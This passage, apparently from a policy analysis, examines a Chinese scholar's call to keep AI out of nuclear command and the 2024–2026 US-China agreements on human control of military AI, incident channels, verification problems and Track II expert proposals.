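He did not withdraw his call for restraint, and the two positions are consistent if he would forbid AI only in the most dangerous areas. But the podcast makes the broadest reading of his 2024 remark less plausible, because he described AI's arrival in air combat, a key military area by any ordinary standard, without objecting. He probably had a short list of areas in mind, with nuclear command at the top, though he has never published one.

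Slezkine had invited him to discuss the dangers, and Zhou said only one sentence about them. When Slezkine suggested that a battlefield without humans would be good news but a society with no need for humans would not, Zhou thanked him and the interview ended. His answer to a closing question in a conversation about other subjects is weak evidence of his priorities, but it suggests that restraint is not the first thing he thinks of when asked about AI.

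### Who should write the rules

Zhou returned to the subject of rules on 30 June 2026, at a Tsinghua lecture by Robin Geiss of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He said that China and the United States, as the dominant AI powers, should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe to act. Yang reported the remark in one sentence of indirect speech. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026) records that Zhou presented Geiss with a commemorative plaque, but omits the remark.

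Geiss made the more specific proposals that day. He thought a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now and suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He wanted Washington and Beijing to take up that idea. He also spoke of keeping AI out of nuclear command. Zhou had called for something similar two years earlier, but Yang does not report him endorsing either the moratorium or the nuclear principle at the lecture, where his remark concerned who should make the rules.

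The remark extends what Zhou said in 2024, when he asked both countries to make an effort but did not speak of them leading others. He gives the same reason as for his sales forecast, which is that China and the United States are ahead in AI. He therefore expects them to sell the weapons and thinks they should write the rules. His plan for no first use also starts with these two countries, but it brings in Britain and France next. His remark on AI mentions Europe only to say not to wait for it.

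Starting with China and the United States is practical because two countries can agree faster than a large conference, and a rule that either of them rejected would leave out much of the technology it was meant to govern. But the leading producers also have the most to lose from strict rules. If Zhou's forecast about the arms trade is right, the two countries would be limiting their own best-selling products, and they might protect drones while restricting things that neither wants to sell. Limits on AI in nuclear command are easier in this respect because no country exports its nuclear command systems.

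A bilateral rule would also leave out seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. One of them, France, ordered an increase in its warheads in March 2026 and decided to stop publishing the size of its arsenal, according to SIPRI. Geiss stressed multilateral work, by his hosts' account. During his visit, he met Chinese officials and two AI companies, and his institute signed a partnership agreement with Tsinghua to formalise its work with Zhou's centre, according to UNIDIR (2026). The bilateral and multilateral approaches could complement each other if China and the United States agreed on a text and then opened it to other countries, as Zhou proposes for no first use.

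Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to many nuclear command, control and communications systems, despite the secrecy around them. They write that it is usually assumed to help mainly with predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces. It is not thought to have a large part in launch authority, targeting or advice during a crisis. If that is correct, China and the United States could still forbid the most dangerous uses before coming to depend on them, and would give up little by doing so. They would give up more under a ban on AI at every step, because they would have to remove tools that already work. Zhou's sentence at Tsinghua is compatible with either rule.

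In his only known interview since then, Zhou spoke to the Singapore broadcaster CNA about relations between China and the United States on 17 September 2026 at the Xiangshan Forum, China's annual defence conference. In its description of *Xiangshan Forum* (2026), CNA attributes the concerns about unchecked AI to delegates and mentions no proposal by Zhou.

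## What the two governments have agreed and whether it would reduce the danger

China and the United States have one written agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, which dates from November 2024 and covers only the decision to use the weapons. Since then the two governments have agreed to talk about AI in general, to alert each other to AI incidents and, according to an American minister, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Zhou asked in April 2024 for AI to be kept out of nuclear command, but none of these agreements keeps it out of any part.

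### From Lima to Shenzhen

At their meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes this wording from the White House's account of the meeting. The agreement is a political statement without legal force. It covers the leader's decision and, by implication, the sending of the order, because a machine that launched weapons on its own would be making the decision in place of people.

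Zhou's colleague Sun describes the same agreement as a principle that nuclear weapons are always under human control. His version is broader than the American text because it could cover the networks around the weapons as well as the decision to use them. Zhou's phrase, "absolute human control of the nuclear command and control system", is closer to Sun's version.

President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced it at a briefing on 19 May, confirming earlier remarks by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). The American fact sheet on the visit, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft, beef and poultry but not AI. The agreement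 to talk does not cover any step of a nuclear alert, and the choice of negotiators made nuclear command an unlikely subject. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, trade teams now mainly coordinate the AI talks, which will probably focus more on export controls and the governance of AI models.

The two governments then agreed to the incident channel during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Bessent had already met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. Xinhua's list of outcomes, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the dialogue and the channel seventh of eight. The American fact sheet contains the same two commitments but calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI),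 the Trump administration's preferred term. The September agreement was firmer than the May one because both governments published it. But neither the Chinese list nor the American wording that Lonergan quotes defines an incident or names the office that would receive notifications.

If the channel covers military systems, it could help at the classification step, when officers are trying to work out whether a strange event is an attack. It would not be used in a nuclear alert if it covers only commercial models that misbehave. According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. That agreement may matter more than the channel, although the list does not connect the memorandum with AI.

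The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to always keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military AI. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that there was one. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, a "major military operation" must not begin unless a person is involved. Neither government has put either version in a written statement or explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

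Bessent's agreement is broader than the Lima statement because it includes conventional war. But it is also weaker, because a commander who orders an operation is "involved" in it even if software then picks every target. A nuclear launch is a major military operation, so the agreement covers nuclear launches, as the Lima statement does. It adds nothing about warning, classification or advice.

Zhou also wanted the two countries to lead in writing rules for others. They could offer their existing statement on human control. France and Britain have made similar statements, and a commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Trump and Xi to bring in the other nuclear powers. But Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He might still accept a narrow nuclear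 pledge, but probably not general rules for military AI.

### A complete ban or agreed red lines

Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) unrealistic and prefers red lines at each step. He wants both sides to weigh the benefits of AI in NC3 as well. He would build on the Lima principle by persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, taking it to the United Nations, and extending it to other strategic weapons.

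He has a good case. A complete ban would treat a program that predicts when a radar will need repair the same as one that recommends a nuclear strike. It would also deny officers software that might expose a false alarm. The two governments would have to agree on where NC3 ends, which would be hard because many conventional sensors feed into it.

Zhou's best reply is that a simple rule lasts longer. Officers may start by using a classifier as a second opinion and stop looking at the raw data after a few years of good results, without crossing a red line on any particular day.

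This reply works better for a ban on certain uses than for a ban on all uses. The two countries could forbid software from recommending a nuclear response during an alert but still let it schedule maintenance. Zhou's words in April 2024 about "this kind of advanced AI" are compatible with such a rule, and Sun would call it a red line. The two men may therefore disagree less than their wording suggests.

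Sun advises against rushing into substantive military talks, but his plan requires the two sides to divide nuclear systems into steps, which they cannot do without telling each other something about how those systems work. He would leave much of the early work to scholars and retired officers, who can draft the categories without seeing secrets. However, only the governments know which of the proposed lines they have already crossed.

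### Bad information in front of a human

National leaders have little reason to let a machine make a decision as consequential as launching nuclear weapons. If neither government intended to do so, the Lima statement rules out something that was not going to happen. The greater danger is that a person makes that decision based on bad information.

The history of false alarms supports this objection. Some of the worst malfunctions in Cold War nuclear warning systems ended safely because human judgement prevailed, according to a 2022 commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank. People can correct a machine only if they are willing to doubt it. An article in China-US Focus warns that fast AI on the battlefield could move too fast for commanders to follow or "seduce" them into escalation.

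A rule about the information officers receive could reduce the danger more than a rule about who makes the launch decision. The invented warning system described earlier raises 0.1 false alarms and 0.001 real ones a year, so about 1 per cent of its alarms are genuine. If officers also had to consult a second sensor with separate software, which confirmed 99 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false alarms, only 0.001 false alarms a year would pass both checks. About half the alarms that passed both would then be genuine. A ban on machine launch decisions would leave the figure at 1 per cent. The second check helps this much only if it is independent of the first. If engineers trained both programs on the same simulated attacks, the programs would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second check would help much less.

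The best defence of the narrow ban is that leaders may be more tempted to delegate in future. Stanciuc quotes two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science who wrote that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make a nuclear decision from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A government that believed its enemy could act that fast might arrange an automatic response in advance. An official who opposed the plan could then point to the president's public promise. The promise is worth keeping for this reason, although it does not address the danger of a false alarm.

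A nuclear crisis may also begin at sea. The CNAS commentary notes that in 2022 nuclear command in both countries still required a human decision, but the defence systems on warships did not. A ship that automatically shot down an aircraft could start a clash between two nuclear powers. Bessent's second version of the Shenzhen agreement might not prevent this, because a government could say that a ship defending itself is not a "major military operation".

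### The survival of China's missiles

The *New York Times* review of Chinese military studies, published on 23 November, points to a danger outside nuclear command, that American AI could help find and destroy China's missiles. According to Stanciuc, Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI makes its missiles much harder to protect. Sun wrote to the newspaper that these risks are a serious concern in Beijing.

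The fear is about China's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. China depends completely on this ability because it pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. It has about 320 silos, but it also relies on mobile launchers and submarines, which survive only while the enemy cannot find them.

AI could change this by picking a mobile launcher out of satellite images within seconds. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the enemy's last sighting is an hour old, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. If the sighting is five minutes old, the circle covers about 35 square kilometres. Roads and terrain reduce both areas, but the search area still shrinks with the square of the delay. The launcher can also keep moving while the attacker decides and the weapon is in flight, so a decision in 90 seconds would itself make mobile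 missiles easier to hit.

Chinese leaders who feared losing their missiles could build more of them, as Zhou recommended in 2025. They could also prepare to launch on warning, which would require faster detection and classification, and so probably more AI. American use of AI outside nuclear command could therefore lead China to use AI in its own nuclear command.

For this reason China might oppose a broad version of Zhou's proposal. If both countries removed AI from their warning systems while the United States kept using it to look for missiles, China would face the same threat with slower warning. The United States is unlikely to stop searching, because the same satellites and software also track ships and conventional forces.

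Zhou's proposal would still help somewhat against this danger. Governments cannot realistically ban AI from all intelligence work, but they can ensure that a frightened leader has a person rather than a program to consult about a doubtful alarm. That lowers the risk that fear leads to a mistaken launch, though it does not address the cause of the fear.

The studies are good evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about, but weaker evidence of what American forces can do. Military researchers often have reason to stress a rival's strength, and the 90-second figure describes a possibility. AI may also help the side under attack. Stanciuc reports that China is testing it to help its missiles evade defences, which would let more of the surviving warheads reach their targets. But Chinese leaders will act on what they believe about their missiles, even if the researchers have overestimated the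 threat.

### How anyone could check

None of the measures announced in September 2026 comes with verification or enforcement. Lonergan therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Sun lists verification as one obstacle to closer cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons.

Satellites that can photograph a missile silo cannot detect what software is running inside a command centre. A government would have to show its rival the code and the network to prove that a computer contains no forbidden AI, and the rival could use that information to plan an attack. Engineers could also install a new version after the inspectors left. The 1998 de-targeting declaration had the same weakness, since a crew could quickly re-enter the old coordinates.

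Some partial checks are possible. Each side could demonstrate how its officers authenticate a launch order and carry it out by hand. This would prove that a human procedure exists, but not that there is no automatic one. For early warning, the two sides could compare how they test their software and how often it misreads harmless events such as announced missile tests. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials could adapt those methods to nuclear warning systems, though he was not speaking of such systems. Outsiders can also read military journals and procurement records, though these reveal more about American systems than Chinese ones.

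A government needs less proof that its rival is keeping a promise when the rival would gain little by breaking it. Each leader has a selfish reason to keep control of the launch decision, so the other can accept a promise to do so with little evidence. But a government may think that secretly using AI for warning and advice would give it an advantage, and its rival would have almost no way to detect this. The narrow form of Zhou's proposal, limited to the launch decision, could therefore work without inspections, while the broad form, which extends to warning and advice, would have to rely on trust, and the two governments have little.

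They would also need common definitions, because an inspector could not enforce a rule if the two sides understood its central phrase differently. In October 2025, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* reported that Chinese and American experts had not agreed on a glossary of AI terms. The Chinese side had begun to work out what "meaningful human control" requires, while the American side did not use the term.

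### What the experts proposed in September 2026

The glossary comes from a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks among scholars, former officials and retired officers that can prepare for official talks. CISS and Brookings have held this dialogue since October 2019. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each team wrote its own definitions so that the other could see exactly what it meant. By June 2026 the two sides had produced three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

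Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published more specific measures in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Zhou works at the centre that co-hosts the dialogue, but that alone isn't evidence that he took part.

AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Sisson wants only humans to have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might have only minutes to judge whether the other government had ordered the attack. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems on its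 own. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks, a shared definition of meaningful human control, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

These measures fill a gap in Zhou's proposal. He would restrict the AI a state puts into its own nuclear command, while Sisson and Jiang would also restrict what its AI does to the other side's. A rule about AI in China's own command system would not stop an American program that collects intelligence from entering a Chinese network that carries warning data. Chinese officers could find the unknown code there and might be unable to tell whether it was copying files or preparing to blind their radars before an attack.

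Compliance would also be somewhat easier to check, because the victim may discover the intrusion. But the rule could make an accident look worse. If both governments have promised that only a human may order such an attack, officers who find one will tend to assume that somebody ordered it. The rule therefore needs the hotline, so that the other government can quickly say its system has gone wrong.

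It is doubtful whether anyone would answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected Chinese spy balloon in February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. That would be far too slow for a missile alert but might be soon enough for a network intrusion that specialists investigate over a week. To respond faster, Beijing would have to let duty officers pass on basic facts before the leadership had decided what to say.

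Neither government has publicly endorsed the experts' proposals. In China, the foreign ministry department that handles nuclear weapons is also formally responsible for AI. Washington divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, and its most visible spokesman on AI talks with China has been the Treasury secretary. For the incident channel to work during a nuclear alert, the two governments will have to connect it to the officers who watch the warning screens.
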